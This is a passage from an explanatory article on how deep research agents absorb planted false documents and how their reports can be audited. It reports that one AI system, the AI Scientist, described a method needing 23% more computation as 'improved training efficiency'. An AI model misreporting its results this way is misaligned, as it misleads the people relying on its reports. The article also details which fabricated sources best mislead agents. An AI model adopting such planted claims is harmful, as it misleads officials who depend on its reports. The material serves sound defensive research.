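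Each task started with 60 documents, one for each combination of four styles, three levels of authority and five institutions per level. Five models with web search classified each document's central claim as real or misleading. If any model classified the claim as real, MisKnow-Agent rewrote the document and the models checked it again. After this filtering and a manual quality check, 5,933 documents remained.

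The researchers tested two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. DeerFlow passes the documents it retrieves fairly directly to the part of the system that writes the report. WebThinker splits the task into narrower searches, compresses what it finds and drafts the report section by section. The main measure is strict:

adoption rate = (reports that endorse the false conclusion) / (all valid reports)

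A report doesn't count if it only mentions the conclusion, attributes it to someone else or refutes it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

### One document and five documents

The table shows the average adoption rate across the six combinations of framework and model, using paper-style documents from high-authority institutions.

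| False documents available | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

No agent came up with the false conclusions by itself, so every agent that adopted one did so because of the added documents. Most of the effect came from the first document, and the others, which repeated its claims under the names of different institutions, added little. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a table from a weak source, the copies helped lead models to favor it over a conflicting table from a stronger source. Here the copies may have mattered less because few web pages would contradict a claim about a software setting that doesn't exist.

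A single false article can also mislead a model when the truth is easy to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles, in which several independent articles supported each true claim. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could use their tools for up to 100 rounds but rarely searched further when sources conflicted. All six models tested, including GPT-5, are now well behind the leading ones.

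An agent can avoid a false conclusion by never retrieving the document or by retrieving it and not believing it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* separates the two:

adoption rate = reach × acceptance

Reach is the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved at least one false document, and acceptance is the share of those tasks on which its report endorsed the conclusion. These are the results with up to three high-authority papers available:

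| Framework and model | Reach | Acceptance | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |

Intern-S1-Pro did much better in WebThinker than in DeerFlow, mainly because it retrieved the false documents less often. It was the only model for which the difference between frameworks was statistically significant. When it did retrieve the documents, it was still more likely than either of the other models to adopt their conclusions. General capability was also a poor predictor of resistance to false conclusions, since DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three on a broad capability index but had the highest adoption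 rate in WebThinker.

### Papers, blogs, news and posts

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its web search on. The table compares the styles, using high-authority institutions throughout, and includes the length the generating model was told to aim for.

| Style | Six open combinations | Gemini Deep Research | Length in words |
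|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 61.0% | 54% | 1,200–2,000 |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% | 700–1,100 |
| News | 44.0% | 34% | 450–800 |
| Post | 37.5% | 28% | 120–300 |

Papers had the highest adoption rate and posts the lowest in every open combination. The agents may respond to features that look like evidence, such as a methods section, a list of results and numbered references. If a personal voice or a good story swayed them more, blogs should have had a higher adoption rate than papers. Relying on those features is sensible when most papers describe real work, but here the paper was no better supported than the post because its results were also invented.

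Length could also explain why agents adopted some styles more than others. The longer the style, the higher its adoption rate. A longer document has more room for detail that seems to support the conclusion, and more text for a search to match. Agents retrieved a false paper on about 92% of tasks. For retrieval to explain the whole gap between papers and posts, they would have had to retrieve a false post on only about 56%, which seems a large drop. Comparing a 300-word paper with a 300-word post would help to separate the effect of length from that of style.

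Length might also explain why references and technical language didn't help the passages that Wan and colleagues edited. Those edits added no substance, whereas a MisKnow-Agent paper also has invented methods and results, and this extra detail may make it more persuasive.

The generating model had to put the same invented figures in all four styles, and even the posts state them bluntly, so none of the styles quite matches the unsupported commentary that a search for "greatest dangers" brings back. The posts in the style comparison also came from supposedly prestigious institutions, so an anonymous stranger's post might do worse than 37.5%. Essays that dramatise a danger without giving figures remain untested.

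The results suggest that a false conclusion presented as a paper could distort the port city's risk ranking. Suppose someone rewrites the essay about the flood barrier as a paper, with a simulation of 10,000 storms and an invented 0.3% yearly chance of a successful attack. With a loss of $500m, the expected loss is $1.5m a year, which ranks the barrier above the flood. Removing the dramatic language would not help, because the invented probability would still go into the table.

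### Who published it

Authority mattered less than style in the open frameworks. The adoption rate was 61.0% for high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. The instructions for generating the documents required equally good writing at every level, so the 14.8-point drop from high to low authority reflects the publisher's name, web address and apparent outlet type.

Gemini reacted far more strongly. It adopted the false conclusion 54% of the time when the source had high authority (a prestigious name), 46% when it had medium authority and 8% when it had low authority (a hobbyist forum). Additional documents also had more effect on Gemini. Its adoption rate was 27% with one document, 54% with three, and between 50% and 56% with four or five. The documents arrived as local files, so Gemini may have treated them as material the user had chosen, which would be a reason to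 give them more weight than a page from an ordinary search.

### When the document arrives

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied when the false documents first appeared. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when they were in the first set of search results, 44.2% when they first appeared in later searches, and 85.5% when they were at the end of the last set, just before the agent wrote its report.

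WebThinker's advantage over DeerFlow depended on when the researchers introduced the documents. With early documents, its adoption rate was 27.7%, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. With last-minute documents, it was 87.7%, slightly worse than DeerFlow's 83.3%. WebThinker's later searches had probably been finding other material that displaced the false claim, which couldn't happen when the document arrived after the last search.

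Part of the increase may come from how the researchers inserted the documents. Just before the report, they added them directly to the results, but in the middle of the research, a document appeared only if it was relevant to the agent's next query. This could explain some of the gap between the middle and the end, but not between the beginning and the end, because they also added the early documents directly.

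A document's position in the results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when the false documents came first, 65.5% when they kept their natural positions and 64.5% when they came last. However, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found that order can have a large effect. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the wrong document first instead of the right one raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the models. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten.

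Differences between the two setups may explain this. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls and faced two directly competing documents, so coming first could serve as a tiebreaker. The false papers in the MisKnow-Agent test usually had no direct rival, and the agents had much longer to read.

Xiao and Yu also found that a model can read the right document and still give the wrong answer. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right one in 193 trials and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

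### Able to judge, but not judging

Three of the five models that filtered the false documents also did the research later. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had labelled every document misleading when asked directly, but it endorsed the documents' conclusions in 65% of its reports when working inside DeerFlow. The models could judge the documents, but as research agents they often didn't apply that ability.

The filter exaggerates that ability. MisKnow-Agent rewrote any document that a model accepted, so documents entered the dataset only after every model had judged them misleading. The filter contained no true documents, so a model that called everything misleading would have passed. The models also had an easier job than the research agents. They judged one document at a time, were instructed to be suspicious of its web address, and searched a web without the false documents. A research agent might have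 three papers from three institutions that all agreed with one another.

Better controlled experiments find a similar gap. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, login details and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to act on the notice. When models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still carried out the harmful action in between 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases. Asking for the rating first reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so it made the models somewhat more likely to use their judgement. But this test is harder than writing a report, because a model that distrusts a notice may still obey the user's direct request.

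In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models also favored one source over another more strongly when asked about the sources directly than when choosing between conflicting tables. The difference was significant in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38 comparisons, models favored one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between tables.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how well 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, judge sources and how far they use those judgements. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. The size of the move had almost no relation to the site's reliability, with a correlation of 0.03. Larger and newer models were no better.

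When the models rated each site's reliability first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an independent measure of reliability, and the size of their moves correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models were therefore moderately good at judging the sites and only moderately consistent in using those judgements. Asking for the rating raised the correlation between the size of their moves and the independent measure to 0.089, which is still very low.

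*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) suggests that a model able to spot a false claim may not check for one unless information is missing. For example, a model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled answers that the passage doesn't say. But when told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, it answers 4,800. Across four small models, making an unsupported premise usable in this way reduced warnings by 8 to 30 points. Madiraju acknowledges that the models may have taken the premise as a hypothetical.

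If the explanation is right, the barrier essay may be less dangerous without a probability than with a false one. A model asked to rank by expected loss might detect that the essay gives no probability, but it would find no such omission in the fake paper, which gives 0.3%.

### Checks before and after research

The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow, using three high-authority papers. In the first, they instructed the agent before the research began to treat retrieved information as unverified, to rely on important claims only if a primary source or independent, reliable sources supported them, and not to trust a claim just because it was well written or often repeated. In the second, a separate agent checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected, qualified or removed what it couldn't support.

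| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped every model. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Intern-S1-Pro went from 76% to 57% with the instruction, 58% with the later check and 62% with both, so combining them brought it no visible benefit over using one. This is only weak evidence that the defences interfere with each other, because a difference of four or five reports in a hundred could easily be chance.

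The agent that ran the later check used the same model as the research agent and searched the same collection, so it could retrieve the false papers again and count them as support. The instruction has a related weakness, since three papers from three invented institutions can pass for independent sources, and each can pass for a primary source because it reports its own experiment. A check that searched a different collection would be a fairer test of verification.

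The adoption rate also doesn't measure whether a defence removed true conclusions too. In tests by Kanaan and colleagues, a simple warning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. An agent that drops every claim it can't confirm would protect the port city from the fake paper, but it might also leave out a real engineer's finding about the barrier's network.

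### What the developers say

When OpenAI launched its research tool, it warned in *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025) that the tool "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors" and often fails to convey uncertainty accurately. OpenAI expected these problems to improve quickly.

Deep Research has since moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, and users can now search specific websites, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, has no warning about rumours. It describes how users can apply their own judgement by editing the research plan, restricting the search to chosen sites or giving those sites priority, and checking the citations. The missing warning is not evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem, because the page gives no measurements of how well the tool now distinguishes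 authoritative information from rumour.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a related fault in the company's own system. Human testers noticed that early agents chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in searches) over better sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped, though Anthropic gives no figures. Since the better sources included personal blogs, format is only a rough guide to quality.

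Anthropic also has a model grade research reports, partly on whether the agent used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. This should count against a content farm but might favour a fabricated paper, which looks more like a primary source than an honest news article does.

Restricting the search to chosen sites would deal with the fabricated paper more directly. If the port city's officials limited the tool to the flood agency, the insurers and a few established journals, it would never retrieve a paper from an invented institute's website. But it would also miss a blog post in which an engineer reveals that the barrier depends on a single unprotected network.

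## Auditing a finished report: citations, one-sidedness and unread evidence

Someone in the port city still has to check the research agent's report, whatever defences the agent has. Opening each cited page to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it can miss conclusions that rest on unsupported opinion. Suppose the report ranks an attack on the flood barrier as the city's greatest danger and cites the essay. The citation is accurate because the essay does call it the greatest danger, but the essay gives no probability to support that opinion.

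Fuller audits examine which sources a report uses, whether it mentions that they disagree, and what the agent left unread. Each of these checks can catch failures that a citation check would miss, but each also misses some.

### Statements, sources and sides

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The audit splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, one showing which statement cites which source and the other showing which source actually supports which statement. Comparing the grids gives two of its eight measures:

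citation accuracy = (citations whose source supports the statement) / (all citations)

citation thoroughness = (citations whose source supports the statement) / (all pairs in which a source supports a statement)

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The sources support its statements in ten places, and the answer correctly cites four of these, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Four more measures give the share of statements that are relevant, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, the share of sources that the answer never cites, and the share of sources needed to support its statements.

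The last two measures apply only to debate questions. An answer is one-sided if it has no statements in favour or no statements against. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and gets the highest of five ratings for confident tone. The table shows four of the eight measures, in percent, for the five deep research systems.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
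|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Copilot | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided, but their cautious wording meant they were never overconfident. Low overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that a report is balanced, since a report can hedge every sentence and still leave out the other side.

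The test for one-sidedness counts a report as two-sided even if it spends thirty paragraphs on the barrier and one sentence on the case for ranking floods higher. Long reports have more room for that sentence, which may have helped GPT-5, whose reports averaged 142 statements, compared with 24 for Gemini's.

Failing the test isn't always a fault either. One of the debate questions is why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites only one side's reasons. And if the evidence strongly favours one answer, a good report may include little support for the other. It is more worrying that, in one example, GPT-5 received two opposite wordings of the same debate and each time took the side the wording implied. Officials should expect a different report if they ask "Why is the barrier our greatest danger?" than if they ask which danger is greatest.

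GPT-5 also scored the reports, including its own. Its confidence ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators, and its judgements of whether a source supports a statement correlated at 0.62, each on 100 examples. These correlations are high enough to separate systems as far apart as GPT-5 and Perplexity, but too low to settle whether a particular sentence has support. About 15% of the cited pages were unreadable, often because of a paywall, so the audit may have missed support for some statements.

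Perplexity's row also looks odd. Its reports averaged about seven relevant statements and six citations. If almost none of those statements had support, most of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements the audit considered irrelevant.

### Real citations to the wrong kind of source

DeepTRACE treats all sources alike as long as they support the text. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also scores whether a source suits the question. The study put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to home repair, to ten models with web search. It kept 761,495 citations after discarding pages that couldn't be retrieved and text that couldn't be assessed. Each citation gets three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 is a failure.

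| Score | What it compares | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The source's purpose and the user's need | An opinion piece cited to explain a cause | 5.1% |
| Suitability | The type of publisher and the subject | A personal blog cited on a medical matter | 27.1% |
| Fidelity | The citing sentence and the page | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

A citation check detects only fidelity failures, so it would miss the 19.8% of citations that failed on suitability alone. The three kinds of failure occurred almost independently, and 0.42% of citations failed on all three, exactly the rate expected by chance.

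Models that did well on one score often did badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources 12.3% of the time. Part of the difference in misrepresentation may come from how the researchers matched text to sources. Anthropic's system returns the cited passage of the answer directly, but for OpenAI's models the researchers had to take the two sentences around each citation marker.

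A reader can't see these differences in the answer itself. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. Failures also add up over a long answer. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers had at least one citation that failed at least one criterion.

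Perplexity's reasoning model had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, but its choice of sources hardly differed. Models from the same provider generally had similar source profiles, and Seo and colleagues suspect that the search system affects the choice of sources more than the model does. If so, a city that switches to a stronger model from the same provider may get more faithful summaries that still rely on the same blogs.

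The scores came from one model, GPT-4o mini, which agreed well with human annotators on 200 examples per task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.788 to 0.879. Expert panels also endorsed the tables that define which sources suit which subjects and needs. The researchers couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the citations, and the missing pages were disproportionately from forums and blogs, so the true rate of unsuitable sources is probably higher than the measured rate.

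The alignment score comes closest to detecting the problem with the barrier essay, but it depends on how the judge classifies the question. "Which danger is greatest?" could ask for a comparison or an opinion, and an opinion piece suits a request for an opinion. The suitability score would depend on where the essay appeared, a weakness it shares with the credibility weights that some retrieval systems use.

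### Disagreement that the report leaves out

A report may use suitable sources faithfully and still hide the fact that they disagree. Ordinary fact-checking scores can miss this, because they count a claim as supported if any source supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead label every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. They report two numbers, both better when lower:

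conflict count = (claims in conflict) / (all claims)

conflict ratio = average over claims of [contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources)]

In the paper's example, four of six claims are in conflict, which gives a conflict count of 0.67.

A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards reports that acknowledge disagreement. Suppose the port city's report has two sources, the essay and an analysis of the loss records. The claim "An attack on the barrier is the city's greatest danger" is in conflict, because the essay supports it and the analysis contradicts it. Changing the claim to "The loss records put flooding first, though one essay ranks an attack on the barrier higher" removes the conflict, because each source supports part of the new claim.

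To test whether a model can detect conflicts, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims from existing datasets, including ConflictingQA. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the datasets' labels 93.5% of the time. The researchers examined 50 of the disagreements by hand and concluded that the label was wrong in 28. True accuracy may therefore be higher, although they didn't recheck cases where the model and the label agreed. The test covers only detecting conflicts in single claims, not the two scores for a whole report.

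Telling models to be balanced barely changed the share of their claims that were in conflict. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 100 short reports from conflicting web pages, that share was 51.3%. It fell to 50.4% with an instruction to hedge, and to 50.2% with detailed rules about attributing views and noting conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

The way the audit measures one-sidedness may partly explain the flat scores. If a report states that "the essay puts the barrier first" and "the records put flooding first", the audit can split this into two claims, each supporting only one side. A report that attributes every view could then score as badly as one that ignores the disagreement. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, and it makes the flat scores weak evidence that the instructions failed.

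Showing a model the detected conflicts improved accuracy more than telling it to consider the evidence carefully. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with retrieved documents. Accuracy rose to 86.8% with the instruction to consider the evidence carefully, and to 89.0% when the model received the conflicts and answered again. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong.

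In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it doesn't protect against a misleading majority. If nine essays rank the barrier first and one sound analysis ranks flooding first, the conflict ratio for the essays' claim is only 0.1, which looks like a minor disagreement.

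If the agent never retrieved the analysis, the audit will show no conflict with the claim, so a report based on ten essays that agree with one another gets a perfect score.

### Did the agent read a fair sample?

To find out what a report is missing, an auditor has to compare the documents the agent read with those it could have read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, call the documents available for a question the candidate pool. Each document has a score between −1 and +1 for the side it supports. Suppose the pool for the port city has five documents on whether a barrier attack is a greater danger than a flood. Two say yes and three say no:

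+1, +1, −1, −1, −1

The pool's average is −0.2, slightly against the barrier. An agent that opens only the first three gets an average of +0.33, slightly in favour. Its report could cite all three accurately and even acknowledge that they disagree.

The documents an agent finds early can also affect what it looks for next. Xiao and colleagues ran a public research agent in pairs of runs with the same first query and the same documents, but ranked the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 64% of the pairs and had opened different sequences of documents in 75%.

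Their correction method works like a pollster's. If a poll reaches too few young people, the pollster gives more weight to the young people it did reach. Similarly, the method gives more weight to a document that the agent was unlikely to open. It first predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent will never read. It then uses the documents that the agent did open to correct the average prediction:

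raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here N is the number of documents in the pool, m̄ is their average predicted score, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. The sum runs over the rounds. For the document opened in each round, Y is its actual score, m is its predicted score, p is the probability that the agent would choose it, and s is the probability that the search would last until that round.

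In the port city's case, suppose every prediction is 0 and the search always lasts three rounds, so s = 1. In each round, the agent has a 35% chance of choosing each supporting document and a 10% chance of choosing each opposing one. Suppose it opens two supporting documents and one opposing one. Each supporting document contributes 1/(5 × 0.35) = 0.57, and the opposing one contributes −1/(5 × 0.10) = −2. The raw estimate is (0.57 + 0.57 − 2)/3 = −0.29, which is much closer to the pool's −0.2 than the plain average of +0.33 is.

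The raw estimate is right on average over many searches, but it can be far off in a single one. If the agent had opened one supporting document and two opposing ones, it would have been −1.14, which is lower than any possible average. The method therefore keeps only part of the correction:

final estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

and moves any result outside the range from −1 to +1 to the nearest limit. The researchers set λ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of −0.29 becomes −0.14.

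They tested the method on 200 questions from medical reviews, using two small models that each ran four rounds of search, and on 36 debate topics, using the public agent. In the table, error is the average distance from the pool's average, and order sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when opposing documents come first instead of supporting ones.

| Test | Average of documents read | Prediction alone | Corrected estimate |
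|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| Medical reviews, order sensitivity | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Public agent, error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Public agent, order sensitivity | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, the correction lowered error by 9.2% and order sensitivity by 39.4% on the medical reviews. On the public agent, it lowered error by 60.1% and order sensitivity by 87.2%.

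The correction itself contributes little to the larger gains. The prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, achieves about 97% of the drop in the public agent's error. That test also used only the first two documents the agent chose, so the plain average was based on little evidence. The medical result is smaller but more convincing, because there the prediction alone did worse than the plain average and combining the two did better than either. In a separate test with up to ten rounds of search, a simpler method had a lower error than the correction (0.243 against 0.310), though its results depended more on document order. This method moved the average of the documents read towards the typical average for other questions.

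The method requires a fixed pool of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one. An agent on the open web has neither, so Xiao and colleagues replaced the public agent's search tool with one that provided both. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, the method gives a range. Suppose the last two of the port city's five documents were out of reach and the other three average +0.33. The missing two could both be +1 or both −1, so the pool's average lies between −0.2 and +0.6, and an official can see from that range that the search didn't settle the question.

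The pool's average can also be wrong. By default, the method weights all documents equally, whereas medical reviewers weight evidence by its quality. In the earlier example of three small drug trials and one large one, the average would be three-quarters of the way towards "prevents deaths". The formula can include weights for quality, but someone must first grade the evidence, much as Cochrane's reviewers do. Without such weights, if the pool contains forty essays about the barrier and two analyses of losses, even a perfect correction would mostly return the essayists' opinion.

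### Evidence met early or often

An agent may also retrieve a document but not use it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the searches of six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, from the steps visible on the agents' web pages. The paper's benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks. For each search, the researchers grouped the retrieved passages by meaning, ranked the groups by relevance to the task, and recorded which groups contained evidence for any of the agent's claims.

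The agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the early ones. They also tended to leave more relevant evidence unused in the later stages, even when the retrieved documents became more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents overlook better information once early findings have filled their input. In the port city, an essay found in the first search could keep its influence even after the sixth search returns the loss records.

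An agent may neglect most of what it retrieves late and still copy a ready-made answer from a late document. That could explain the apparent conflict with *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, in which false documents did the most damage when they arrived last. Those documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, and they stated a conclusion it could adopt directly.

The agents also used evidence more often when many passages repeated it. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for repetition, but their counting method could produce the gap even if the agents had no such preference. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so large groups have more chances to be counted. If an agent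 used each passage with a probability of 10%, regardless of its content, it would ignore 81% of groups with two passages and 35% of groups with ten. Schuster and colleagues found that adding exact copies of a table changed models' answers, which is better evidence that repetition matters.

The audit can also show whether an agent admits that it found no answer. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers changed a detail so that no answer fitted. Gemini never rejected these questions, even with two attempts at each, and OpenAI's agent rejected 28% of them. An agent from Salesforce rejected 80%, but it failed every comparable question that had an answer. No record contains the probability of an attack on the flood barrier, so an agent like Gemini's might well supply a figure anyway.

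All these rates come from a deliberately hard test. Three-quarters of the tasks were the ones on which two other agents had made the most errors, so ordinary searches should go better. The part of the audit that checks claims was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% on a test of scientific claims. Two annotators also checked 20 searches by hand, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.83, and the researchers used the agreed labels to refine the audit.

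### Linking each claim to its evidence

An auditor who has to reconstruct a search afterwards may spend as long on it as the original research would have taken. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that agents should record the links between claims and evidence while they work. Each claim would point to specific passages through the reasoning steps in between, and each link would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". They propose four measures:

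coverage = (claims traceable to a source) / (all claims)

soundness = (citations whose source supports the claim) / (all citations)

contradiction transparency = (conflicts the report discloses) / (conflicts among its sources)

audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim

Soundness is close to DeepTRACE's citation accuracy, and contradiction transparency is similar to ConflictScore. The new element is the reasoning that connects the source to the claim.

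A log of the agent's actions is a poor substitute for a record of its reasoning. The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, had the goal of reducing the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and it still reported "improved training efficiency" in its paper. The logs recorded what the system ran but not why it treated the increase in computation as a success, and independent evaluators spent hours reading code to work out what had happened.

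Here is how such links might look for the port city's report:

| Claim | Linked evidence | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| A flood has a 2% chance each year | One flood in fifty years of city records | Relevant, but based on one event |
| A successful attack would cost $500m | An engineer's damage estimate | Open to challenge on its assumptions |
| An attack is the greatest danger | The essay's opening sentence | An assertion with no probability |

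The last row shows the weakness that a citation check missed at the start. The essay supports the claim only by saying the same thing, and gives no reason to rank the attack above the flood. Besides labelling the link "supports", the record needs to show what kind of support it is.

The usual objections are that such records cost too much, slow the agent down and will become unnecessary as models improve. Rasheed and colleagues answer the third objection by arguing that users need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is true. They are right, but they offer an argument rather than an experiment, and we still need to test whether the links save auditors time.

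There is some evidence that models can learn to judge documents before answering. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained four open-weight models to judge each document, name the kind of conflict among them, and then write a cited answer or refuse. The test had 736 questions, including 128 that couldn't be answered from the documents. The researchers scored refusals with F1, which is high only if a model refuses when it should and rarely otherwise. The untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826.

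The trained models also cited their evidence more reliably than the untrained ones when the prompt was only 40 words long. Some untrained models did about as well when given detailed instructions, so the training would make a large difference for a user who types a short question.

The models that scored the answers agreed well with human reviewers on whether claims had cited support (kappa 0.78), but much less on whether an answer had handled the conflict properly (kappa 0.41). A disputed ranking depends most on the second judgement, which is the hardest to automate. The training labels also rated a source's quality from its web address alone, so a model could learn to write "supports" beside the barrier essay without learning to check what the essay's claims are based on.

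The evidence a model records may also differ from the evidence that influenced its answer, since Naphade found that models are poor at identifying which document decided their answer. An agent could link its ranking to the loss records and still have put the barrier first because of the essay. A leave-one-out test could reveal this.

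## Testing whether one article changed a risk ranking

The port city's officials can run a leave-one-out test, comparing the model's rankings with and without the essay. They need to run each version more than once, because the ranking might change between runs anyway. If the essay did cause the change, they still need to find out whether its facts or its dramatic style were responsible.

A fuller test reruns the model many times on several versions of the essay, keeping the question and the other documents fixed. Web search stays off because it could bring in different documents on each run. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports on 2,961 runs in which the company SparkToro asked AI tools to recommend brands. The tools gave the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time, and fresh searches may have caused some of that variation.

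### Measuring the distance between two rankings

Suppose the city has ten documents, including the essay, and asks for a ranking of five risks by expected yearly loss. A is a flood, B a cyberattack, C a warehouse fire, D the barrier disabled during a storm, and E the collapse of a harbour crane. Here are two invented results:

| Documents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Without the essay | A B C D E |
| With the essay | D A B C E |

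Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of risks and checks whether both rankings put the same one higher:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Five risks make ten pairs. The essay moves D above A, B and C, which reverses three pairs and leaves seven unchanged, so tau = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

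Tau doesn't show which risk moved, so the officials should also record D's position. If A fell from first place to fourth, tau would also be 0.4, although D would have risen only one place. Tau also treats a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, so it is a poor fit for a city that can afford to deal with only one danger. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) adds a measure that suits this case, the share of rankings that put the same item first.

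### How much rankings vary by themselves

If two runs on identical documents give A B C D E and A C B D E, one neighbouring pair has swapped and tau is 0.8, a difference due to noise alone. The essay's tau of 0.4 is well below that, so its effect exceeds the noise if the same pattern holds over many runs.

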